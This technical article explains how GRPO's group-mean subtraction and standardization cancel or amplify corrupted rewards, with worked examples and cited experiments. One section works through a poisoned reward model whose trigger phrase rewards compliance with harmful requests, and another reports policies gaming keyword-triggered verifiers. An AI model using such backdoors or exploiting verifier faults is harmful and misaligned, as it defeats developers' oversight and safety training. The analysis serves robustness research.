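# How group-relative advantage normalization in GRPO cancels or amplifies corrupted rewards

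## What does GRPO do with rewards, and how can rewards be corrupted?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training large language models. For each prompt, it samples several responses from the model, scores them, and makes those that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO for training on mathematics problems, and it became widely known a year later through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty scoring, reports that most open reasoning models are now based on the R1 recipe.

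The scores contain errors, and GRPO doesn't use them directly. It subtracts the group's mean from each score and then usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes any error that all the responses share. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny error in only some of the scores into a full-sized training signal. The damage therefore depends on how the error is distributed within the group and how far apart the true scores were.

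### Policies, rewards and updates

The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a cycle in which the policy generates responses to training prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer takes gradient steps based on the scores.

A *reward model* is usually a language model adapted to output a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a human or an AI has marked the better one. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes this training as binary classification, where the loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a reward model could add 5 points to every response to a given prompt and fit its training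 data equally well.

A *verifier* is a program or model that marks a response right or wrong, or counts the tests it passes. Some verifiers extract the final answer and compare it with an answer key. Others run the response, such as a program that must pass unit tests. Still others are language models that judge the response against a reference.

The policy has to turn these scores into a change of its parameters. The goal is a higher expected reward, and the standard derivation, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out step by step, gives its gradient as

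∇J = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy produces response y, R(y) is the reward for y, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. A *policy-gradient update* approximates this average by sampling some responses, computing their rewards, and moving the parameters in each response's direction by an amount proportional to its reward.

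Raw scores make the gradient estimate very noisy. Suppose a policy picks response A (reward 11) or response B (reward 10) with equal probability, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. Raising that parameter raises log π(A) at a rate of 0.5 and lowers log π(B) at the same rate. The gradient estimate from one sample is therefore either 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 or 10 × (−0.5) = −5. These average to the correct value, 0.25, but half of the estimates have the wrong sign and all are at least twenty times too large in magnitude. Subtracting 10.5, the mean reward, from both rewards removes the noise, because the estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 for B.

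The number subtracted is a *baseline*. Subtracting it does not change the average gradient, as long as it does not depend on the response it applies to. Because probabilities sum to one, the expected value of ∇ log π(y) is the gradient of the constant 1, which is zero, so any fixed multiple of it is also zero. Subtracting a baseline also reduces noise in real training, though never as completely as in the toy example. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a response.

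### The GRPO formula

Before GRPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it costs a good deal of memory and computation. GRPO does without it and uses the other responses to the same prompt. It samples a *group* of G responses, collects their rewards r_1 to r_G, and gives response i the advantage

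A_i = (r_i − mean) / (σ + ε)

The mean and the standard deviation σ, or *group spread*, both come from the rewards within that one group. Every token of a response receives the same advantage. The *stabilizer* ε is a small constant that the original formula in *DeepSeekMath* did not have. Later work usually adds it to avoid division by zero, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) uses 0.000001. In a *unanimous group*, where every response gets exactly the same reward, the stabilizer makes every advantage zero, where the formula would otherwise give zero divided by zero.

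After GRPO computes the advantages, it applies clipping and, usually, a KL penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one has left a set range, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop the penalty because they reason that a rule-based verifier, unlike a reward model, does not become less accurate as the policy's responses change. That seems too optimistic for verifiers with exploitable faults, since a policy can drift towards the responses that trigger them.

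For example, if four responses receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the deviations are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squared deviations average 0.05, so the group spread is √0.05, or about 0.224. Dividing each deviation by the spread gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The stabilizer is too small to affect these figures. Training lowers the probability of the first two responses and raises that of the last two, and it weights the lowest- and highest-reward responses about three times as heavily as the middle two.

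This calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G. Some implementations, including that of Plesner and colleagues, divide by G − 1 instead, which raises the standard deviation to 0.258 and shrinks the outer advantages to ±1.16. For a fixed group size, the choice rescales every advantage by the same factor, so it has little effect on what follows.

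In the first use of GRPO, which was on a larger scale, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses for each question drawn from a set of about 144,000. They scored the responses with a learned reward model, although many later descriptions present GRPO as a method for verifiers only. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### Mean-only GRPO

In March 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It drops the division by the group spread, which they criticized for giving some prompts more weight than others, and it also drops a separate division by response length. Only the first of these changes concerns rewards. *Mean-only GRPO* will mean any variant that makes it, with the advantage

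A_i = r_i − mean

and *standardized GRPO* will mean the original, with the division.

Mean-only GRPO is nearly identical to an older estimator, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues credit to Kool and colleagues (2019) and applied to language models in the same month that *DeepSeekMath* appeared. RLOO compares each response with the average of the *other* responses in its group. Call that average m_i. The rewards of the whole group sum to r_i + (G − 1)m_i, so the group mean is that sum divided by G, and subtracting it from r_i gives

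r_i − mean = ((G − 1)/G) · (r_i − m_i)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give this two-line proof. Multiplying a mean-only advantage by G/(G − 1) therefore yields the RLOO advantage. With four responses the factor is 4/3:

| Reward | Mean-only GRPO | RLOO | Standardized GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
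| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.34 |

The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it depends on the response it is applied to, and the argument that baselines are harmless does not strictly cover it. RLOO does not have this problem, and the identity resolves it for the group mean. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that the two differ only by a constant factor, which a slightly different learning rate makes up for.

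Dividing by σ multiplies every mean-only advantage in a group by the same factor, which is 4.47 in the group above. That factor depends on the spread of the group's rewards, so it varies from prompt to prompt, and no single learning rate can undo it. Bay and Yearick conclude that dividing by σ, unlike subtracting the mean, changes what training optimizes.

### A notation for corrupted rewards

The reward that reaches the formula may not be the one its designer intended. It helps to split it into three parts:

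r_i = f_i + c + δb_i

The *clean reward* f_i is the score that response i would get from an uncorrupted source. The *shared offset* c is an error that is the same for every response in the group but can differ between prompts. The last term, *response-specific corruption*, adds an error δ to responses that have some feature (b_i = 1) and nothing to the rest (b_i = 0), so a negative δ is a penalty.

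Suppose a reward model scores all responses to Portuguese prompts 0.3 too high and adds another 0.1 whenever a response flatters the user. Two responses to a Portuguese prompt both deserve 0.4, but the plain one receives 0.7 and the flattering one 0.8. Subtracting the group mean removes the 0.3, which raises the mean by as much as it raises each reward, but leaves a difference of 0.1 between two equally good responses.

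It is common to write a reward as the clean reward plus an error. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) does this for GRPO with an AI judge, but its error is independent random noise on each response. Real corruption can also be more complicated than one offset and one feature. Several features may carry errors at once, which adds more terms of the same kind. With right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the error depends on the clean reward. For example, a keyword that forces a pass adds 1 to the reward for a wrong response and nothing to the reward for a right one.

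### Where the corruption comes from

One source of corruption is an attacker who alters preference data to change what a reward model learns to score highly. Altering a small fraction of the data seems to be enough. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which attackers manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the preference labels. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the poisoned pairs teach a reward model to prefer compliance with harmful requests when a trigger is present, and PPO then trains the policy on that reward model's scores. In the notation above, compliance in the presence of the trigger is the feature b, and the attack makes δ positive.

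The same paper calls GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", on the grounds that its rewards come from rules rather than preference labels. This is true when GRPO uses a rule-based verifier, but not when it uses a reward model, as it did when Shao and colleagues first ran it.

Reward models also make errors without an attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes poisoning from ordinary noise in preference data, which arises because annotation is hard, experts are scarce and annotators differ systematically. Some of the resulting errors are consistent biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence, agreement with the user, answer position and redundant whitespace among the features that can change a reward model's score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that state-of-the-art reward models still have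 such biases, including a bias toward the writing style of particular model families.

Verifiers also make errors, and Gupta and Joshi collect many measurements of them. Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and pass incorrect programs. Language models used as judges also tend to accept too much, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon. The answer key may also be wrong, and in some set-ups the policy can tamper with the checker.

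Developers also add terms to the reward on purpose. Plesner and colleagues subtract 0.25 from responses that lack a properly marked block of Python code, which is sensible if the graders need that block. But *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that dense rewards for prediction made GRPO-trained agents collapse. A badly chosen bonus also has the form δb_i, but the developer sets δ explicitly.

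### Random and directed corruption

Corruption from any of these sources can be random or directed, and this distinction matters most for training. *Random* corruption is unrelated to what a response contains, so it reinforces a given feature in some groups and discourages it in others, and much of the effect cancels over many groups. *Directed* corruption is response-specific corruption that consistently favours one feature, so the policy can learn to produce more of that feature.

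*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between random and systematic verifier errors. An error counts as random if, given the true verdict, it is independent of both the prompt and the response. The systematic category is broader than directed corruption because it would include errors that depend only on the prompt, which belong in c.

They tested the difference on sums of decimal numbers, where they could compute the true answer and then corrupt the verifier in controlled ways. Moderate random flips delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Passing every response that contained a chosen keyword did more harm, and the amount of harm depended on the word. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of mostly correct solutions, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier.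 With "python", the policy learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%.

Directed errors do not always do this much harm. When the verifier wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using the format and then learned almost as well as before. The experiments mainly used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps the division by the spread, but results were similar with Dr. GRPO, which removes it. Removing the division evidently does not prevent the harm from a verifier that gives full reward for a keyword.

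Most of the experimental evidence concerns accidental error. The training studies that Gupta and Joshi tabulate mostly flip rewards artificially or rely on a verifier's existing faults. Many of the noise models also assume that each response's error is independent of the others in its group, which *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) questions. Researchers have studied deliberate reward poisoning under GRPO much less. The formula uses only the G reward values, so an error of 0.1 on the same responses produces the same advantages whether it came from an annotator's mistake or an attacker. But an attacker can choose the feature and, within limits, the size of δ.

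## Which corruption does subtracting the group mean remove?

Subtracting the group mean removes the shared offset c completely, however large it is, and leaves every difference between two responses as it was. Averaging r_i = f_i + c + δb_i over the group gives f̄ + c + δb̄, where f̄ is the average clean reward and b̄ is the fraction of responses that carry the feature. Then

r_i − mean = (f_i + c + δb_i) − (f̄ + c + δb̄) = (f_i − f̄) + δ(b_i − b̄)

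The group spread is the standard deviation of these deviations, so it doesn't depend on c either. Standardized GRPO therefore cancels the offset exactly, as mean-only GRPO does. For example, adding 5 to the rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 raises the mean from 0.5 to 5.5. The deviations stay at −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the standardized advantages stay at −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Standardized GRPO also removes a positive scale factor. Multiplying every reward in a group by a > 0 multiplies both the deviations and the spread by a, so their ratio stays the same, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves. Rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give the same four advantages again, whereas in mean-only GRPO the advantages become ten times as large. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) adds the conditions that the stabilizer is zero and the spread is not. A stabilizer of 0.000001 makes a meaningful difference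 only in groups whose spread is almost that small.

Subtracting the mean leaves δ(b_i − b̄). Responses with the feature keep (1 − b̄)δ of the bonus and the others lose b̄δ, so the gap between them is still δ. Independent random errors mostly remain too. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* writes what is left of each as the error minus the group's average error, which has a variance of 1 − 1/G times the original. In a group of eight, subtracting the mean removes an eighth of the original variance.

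### Why reward models produce shared offsets

Reward models have a built-in reason to produce errors of the form c. The usual training objective is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

where x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. Both responses answer the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, a study of reward models as filters for training data, spell out the consequence. Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻,

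r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The two reward models have the same loss, the same pairwise accuracy and the same ranking of responses to every prompt. Preference data therefore can't determine the level of a prompt's scores. A regression loss on numerical ratings does constrain that level, because it penalizes the error in each score rather than the error in the difference between two scores.

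In practice, reward model scores vary a great deal from prompt to prompt. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human helpfulness ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores. The estimate for the human ratings was −1%, effectively zero. But three of the six models were trained on numerical ratings rather than pairs, so the gap in the Bradley-Terry objective can't be the whole explanation.

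### A trigger phrase in the prompt

The same algebra determines which backdoors can work. Suppose an attacker corrupts a reward model so that it adds 2 points when the prompt contains a certain phrase. A harmful request with this phrase gets three refusals and one response that complies. The table gives the mean-only advantages when the bonus goes to all four responses and when it goes only to the one that complies.

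| Response | Clean reward | Advantage, no bonus | Advantage, bonus for all | Advantage, bonus for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Refusal B | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| Refusal C | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Compliance | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 1.05 |

Subtracting the group mean removes the bonus given to all four responses, because they answer the same prompt and so share the trigger. It does not remove the bonus for compliance, which still raises the complying response by the full 2 points relative to the average refusal, from 0.6 below it to 1.4 above. Training therefore now makes compliance more probable. If all four responses had complied, this bonus would have cancelled too.

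An attacker who poisons preference pairs normally produces the second kind of bonus. Each label marks one of two responses to the same triggered prompt as better, so training on it directly teaches only the difference between them. Any change in the prompt's overall reward level is a side effect. Subtracting the mean therefore gives little protection against attacks like the one in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*.

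### How other baselines handle the offset

Like a baseline, a reward offset that depends only on the prompt does not change the expected gradient. It adds noise, and baselines differ in how much of it they remove.

Without a baseline, all of the corruption remains. If it adds 5 to the rewards of four responses whose clean rewards range from 0.2 to 0.8, their weights range from 5.2 to 5.8, so training pushes up the probability of even the worst response.

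Subtracting a mean over the whole batch, or a running mean over recent batches, removes only the average offset. Suppose a second prompt has the same clean rewards and no offset. The batch mean is then 3.0. Whatever its clean reward, every response to the first prompt gets a positive advantage, between 2.2 and 2.8, and every response to the second gets a negative one, between −2.8 and −2.2.

Training can still work despite this noise. *REINFORCE++* (2025) normalizes advantages over the whole batch and can work with a single response per prompt. In a test with a Bradley-Terry reward model, where we would expect arbitrary offsets, it scored 46.7, while GRPO with four responses per prompt scored 46.8. Its policy also drifted less from its starting point than GRPO's did.

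Pooling did more harm in an experiment on visual agents. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) trained agents on sets of photos that differ only in one small object, so that the same question has a different answer for each photo. An agent that always answers "smartphone" without looking is right on one photo in three. If the responses to all three photos form one group, each lucky guess gets an advantage of 1.41. If each photo has its own group, every advantage is zero. Agents trained with separate groups got 59.3% of the test sets entirely right, compared with 52.6% for agents trained with pooled groups. The rewards were accurate, but differences in average reward between photos affect a pooled baseline just as an offset would. Pooling also changed the standard deviation in the denominator, so the baseline may not explain the whole gap.

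PPO's learned critic can remove an offset only after learning it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that PPO can make different updates for equivalent rewards. In the simplest case, the advantage is r(x, y) − V(x), where V is the critic's prediction. If the reward rises by c(x), V(x) must rise by the same amount to keep the advantage unchanged, but a critic that starts from the same initial weights has not yet made that change. The part of c(x) that the critic has not learned remains in the advantage of every response to the prompt.

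Venkatraman and colleagues note that critics are least reliable early in training, and that an imperfect critic keeps the gradient correct on average but can make it noisier. In their experiments, an ordinary critic did worse than the group mean on Sudoku but better on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, so exactly cancelling the prompt's level does not always help more than the token-by-token credit a critic can give.

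Wu and colleagues' remedy was to sample two responses and use half the difference between their rewards. This is the mean-only GRPO advantage for a group of two, and they published it a few months before *DeepSeekMath*. In GPT-4's comparisons, responses from the model trained with this pairwise method beat those from the PPO-trained model 57% of the time. The method also replaced PPO's token-by-token updates with updates on whole responses, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the cancellation.

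Any baseline computed from rewards for the same prompt cancels c exactly. RLOO and ReMax both use such a baseline. As Shen and colleagues describe it, ReMax subtracts the reward of one extra response, which the policy generates by always choosing the most probable next token.

### Where the cancellation stops

The proof assumes that the error adds the same amount to every reward in the group. A cap on the reward can violate this assumption. If a grader adds 0.3 to clean rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 but can't award more than 1, the corrupted rewards are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The gap between the two best responses shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, and subtracting the mean doesn't restore it.

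Subtracting the group mean removes an offset that differs between prompts, but not a difference in scale. Suppose a reward model spreads its scores ten times as widely on coding prompts as on poetry prompts, even though the true quality of the responses varies equally on both. Mean-only GRPO then gives the coding responses advantages ten times as large. Dividing all advantages by one batch-wide number doesn't change this ratio. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* measures a group's weight by the sum of its squared advantages, which gives the coding group a hundred times the weight. Dividing by each group's own spread gives both groups the same weight.

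This division also removes intended differences in scale. Lin and colleagues' own training method gives more weight to a photo when the agent answers the other photos in the set correctly. They use a batch-wide scale because a per-group scale would cancel this weight. The division also can't distinguish rewards whose scale has been compressed from rewards for responses that really are almost equally good.

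Some errors look like shared offsets but are only partly shared. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models rarely learn the undetermined level c(x) as an offset that depends only on the prompt. The model takes the prompt and response together as input, so if the training responses to a kind of prompt all have the same format, the model can learn to associate part of the offset with that format. A reward model that has learned a high offset for academic papers may then overrate a paper written in answer to a request for a short brief. If only some responses in a group have the favoured format, the error differs between responses, and subtracting the group mean does not remove it.

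In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The original reward model ranked a technical article (−3.01) above an actual advertisement (−3.15). The paper's correction adds an output that estimates the prompt's overall score level, trains it together with the reward model, and subtracts it from the scores. The new reward model ranked the advertisement (−4.19) above the article (−5.76). The estimate depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it can't reorder two responses to that prompt, and GRPO would cancel it anyway when subtracting the group mean. The better order must come from the change in how the reward model was trained.

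### What subtracting the mean discards

Subtracting the group mean can also remove accurate information, such as how difficult the prompt is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, counts the removal of difficulty as a benefit, since a critic has to estimate it and may get it wrong. But the subtraction also means that rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* points out that in a unanimous group, whether all right or all wrong, only the KL penalty, if there is one, still moves the policy.

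Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much a reward model's average score for each prompt helps in selecting data. They kept the best-scoring 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts, first by raw score and then after subtracting the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, an earlier set of rated responses, raw scores selected responses with an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The subtraction lowered average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. The prompt average that GRPO subtracts therefore reflects some real differences in quality as well as arbitrary ones.

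GRPO doesn't necessarily need this information. Data selection compares responses to different prompts, but a policy chooses among responses to the prompt it was given, and adding the same constant to all their rewards doesn't change which response is best.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoRPO* that a failed response should never get a positive advantage. Subtracting the group mean can give it one. If negative rewards mean failure and a group scores −2, −2, −2 and −1, the mean is −1.75, so the last response gets an advantage of 0.75. They instead subtract the group mean or a fixed correctness threshold, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0, the last response gets −1. Models they trained this way on coding did better on mathematics than GRPO-trained ones, and models they trained this way on mathematics did better on coding.

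If a reward of −1 marks real partial progress, GRPO's advantage of 0.75 is appropriate, because making that response more probable raises the expected reward. But if the grader distinguishes among failures arbitrarily, the advantage is a mistake that reinforces an arbitrary feature of the response.

The threshold also brings back the shared offset c. When the threshold is higher than the group mean, the advantage is r_i minus a fixed number, so c does not cancel. An offset of +3 turns the rewards above into 1, 1, 1 and 2, which raises the mean above the threshold and restores the last response's advantage of 0.75. An offset of −3 can give every correct response in a good group a negative advantage. The method therefore suits graders whose pass mark means the same thing on every prompt, which Bradley-Terry training does not ensure.

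A more serious loss occurs when the shared part of the reward depends on which responses the policy sampled. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards for diversity, where each response's reward depends on the others in its group. In a group of two, a penalty for giving the same answer falls equally on both responses, so subtracting the group mean removes it, just as it removes c. But this penalty affects the expected gradient, unlike an offset that depends only on the prompt, so removing it changes what the policy learns.

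One experiment used mean-only GRPO, with two responses per question, to train a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion questions. The model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. An estimator that credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward lowered the error to 0.08.

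## How much of real reward error is shared within a group, and does sharing protect training?

In the first direct measurement, about half of the variance in verifier errors came from differences between groups and half from differences between responses to the same prompt. An error shared across a group leaves training unaffected only if it adds the same amount to every reward. A verifier that swaps right and wrong for a whole group reverses the training signal, and one that rejects every response in the group removes it.

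### How alike are verifier errors within a group?

In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Esther Xin sampled eight responses per problem from the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B and obtained 24,998 complete groups. The math problems came from GSM8K, MATH and DeepMath-103K. Four rule-based checkers compared each final answer with the answer key. The strictest required an exact string match, while the most lenient also accepted equivalent fractions, decimals and percentages.

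Xin summarized the errors with the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how much more alike the members of one group are than members of different groups. Let e_i be 1 if the checker misjudged response i and 0 if it didn't. The correlation is

ρ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

The correlation between reward errors within a group is 0 if errors are unrelated to which group a response belongs to, and 1 if the checker always misjudges either all or none of a group's responses. The estimate was 0.530, with a 95% interval of 0.500 to 0.560.

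The *effective sample size* converts this into a number of independent errors. The average of eight errors with this correlation is as variable as the average of

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70

independent ones. Xin takes this as a problem for the argument that the group mean is robust because errors average out. But GRPO subtracts the group mean from rewards that contain the same errors, so correlation can actually help. Suppose every error lowers a reward by 1. The subtraction leaves seven eighths of the error variance if the errors are independent, but only 41% with a correlation of 0.530, because it removes the 53% that lies between groups as well as an eighth of the rest.

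The correlation depended heavily on the form of the answer:

| Form of the answer | Groups | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number with a unit in words | 2,444 | −0.001 |
| Trailing whitespace | 1,723 | 0.093 |
| Small number | 8,648 | 0.381 |
| Fraction | 3,826 | 0.469 |
| Other symbolic expression | 7,550 | 0.586 |
| Interval or tuple | 147 | 0.664 |
| Radical | 270 | 0.685 |

A plausible reason for the zero at the top is that some responses include the unit and others don't. If a checker accepts "5" and rejects "5 metres", two equally good responses to one prompt get different rewards, and training discourages including the unit. A checker that can't parse radicals is more likely to fail on all the correct responses to a prompt at once.

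A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a correlation of 0.657, or 1.43 independent errors per group. This is only weak evidence that correlation rises with ability, because Xin collected only about 6,500 groups from the larger model and, unlike the smaller model, it ran in a compressed form.

Xin also cautions that differences in prompt difficulty may cause part of the correlation. Suppose a checker never errs on half of the prompts and errs on the other half with probability 0.5, independently for each response. The correlation is then 0.33, entirely because the error rate differs between prompts. Subtracting the group mean removes a third of the overall error variance, or slightly more, but in the groups where errors occur it removes only the average error and leaves the random differences between responses.

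More basically, Xin doesn't explain how the analysis identified errors. Two annotators judged 5,556 of the responses, but the correlation doesn't use their labels. It uses only the checkers' verdicts and the answer key, which aren't enough to identify every wrong verdict. If the analysis counted some correct rejections as errors, the correlation would partly measure how often responses to one problem are all right or all wrong. I therefore trust the contrast between answer forms more than the exact figure of 0.530.

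Xin also recomputed the advantages under each checker. For any two checkers, at most 0.83% of groups contained a response whose advantage changed sign. Each checker gave every response the same reward in about two thirds of the groups, so all the advantages in those groups were zero. All four checkers can make the same mistake, so the low figure doesn't show that errors rarely matter.

### Shared errors that are not shared offsets

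The intraclass correlation records whether verdicts are wrong together, but not what the errors do to the rewards. Take a group of two right responses followed by two wrong ones:

| Verifier's behaviour | Rewards | Standardized advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Judges correctly | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Adds 0.5 to every reward | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Swaps every verdict | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
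| Rejects every response | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Accepts every response | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Swaps only the first verdict | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |

Only the added 0.5 is an offset shared by every response. Swapping every verdict applies one rule to the whole group, but it subtracts 1 from the rewards of right responses and adds 1 to those of wrong ones. Subtracting the group mean can't undo these errors because they differ between responses. Rejecting every response subtracts 1 from the rewards of right responses and leaves those of wrong ones unchanged, which removes the reward difference that training needs.

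The same behaviour is harmless when all the clean rewards are equal. If all four responses are right, rejecting them all subtracts 1 from each reward, and the advantages are zero with or without the error. Xin's measure therefore counts a group with eight wrong verdicts as perfectly correlated whether the errors cancel out or reverse the signal. Most answer checker errors are rejections of correct answers, so when checkers fail on a whole group, they usually erase the signal rather than reverse it.

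### Flipped test results in code training

Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns of reward error by training two open models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, with sixteen responses per group. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the fraction that a response passes. For each pattern, they flipped test results at a rate of 10%, drawing new flips each time training returned to a problem. They then measured the average reward on 90 other problems with uncorrupted tests. The table gives the final figures, with standard deviations across seeds where they used more than one.

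| Results that flip together | Qwen3 8B | Seeds | GLM4 9B | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean training) | 0.884 ± 0.013 | 4 | 0.884 ± 0.006 | 3 |
| All results in the group | 0.883 ± 0.019 | 6 | 0.895 ± 0.012 | 3 |
| One test, for every response | 0.881 ± 0.007 | 2 | 0.869 | 1 |
| All tests, for one response | 0.863 ± 0.012 | 2 | 0.835 | 1 |
| None (each flips separately) | 0.852 ± 0.014 | 2 | 0.864 | 1 |

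For Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training, flips common to the group lowered the score after training by at most 0.3 percentage points, while flips that differed between responses lowered it by 2.1 and 3.2 points. The evidence for this ordering is only suggestive. Averaged over two late checkpoints, whole-group flips lowered the score by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues give no intervals for the other three patterns, and two seeds are too few for a useful one. With GLM4 9B, flipping one test for every response did hardly better than flipping each result separately.

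The average corrupted reward can't explain the differences, because at flip rate p, a response with clean reward r has an expected reward of p + (1 − 2p)r under all four patterns. The patterns differ in whether the flips preserve the comparisons within a group. If all sixteen responses pass a test, flipping that test for everyone subtracts 1/3 from every reward, which is a shared offset. Flipping it for only some of them gives equally good responses different rewards, which can happen even in a unanimous group.

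Whole-group flips are the surprising case, since each one reverses the advantages. A flip changes every reward from r_i to 1 − r_i and the mean from r̄ to 1 − r̄, so

(1 − r_i) − (1 − r̄) = −(r_i − r̄)

The group spread stays the same, so the advantage A_i becomes −A_i in both standardized and mean-only GRPO. The group keeps its correct advantages with probability 1 − p and gets the reversed ones with probability p. The average is

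(1 − p)A_i + p(−A_i) = (1 − 2p)A_i

With a flip rate of 10%, the average advantage is 0.8 times the clean one, and it keeps the correct sign at any flip rate below 50%. Training still works here because correct groups outnumber reversed ones. Subtracting the mean does not remove the error from any affected group.

The noise also grows as the average shrinks. The standard deviation of the corrupted advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)) times the size of A_i. At 10% that is 0.6, against an average of 0.8. At 40% it is 0.98, against an average of only 0.2. Qwen3 8B's results deteriorated sharply over this range:

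| Share of groups flipped | Late average reward | Change from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Each noisy setting had four seeds. The interval at 50% extends beyond what is possible because the seeds varied so much.

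The formula needs two qualifications. First, responses without a properly marked code block kept their −0.25 penalty regardless of what happened to the tests, so even a flipped group favoured responses with one. This may be why the best checkpoints at 50% averaged 0.599, above the untrained model's 0.487. Second, clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently once a token's probability has moved far enough, so reversing an advantage doesn't always exactly reverse the update.

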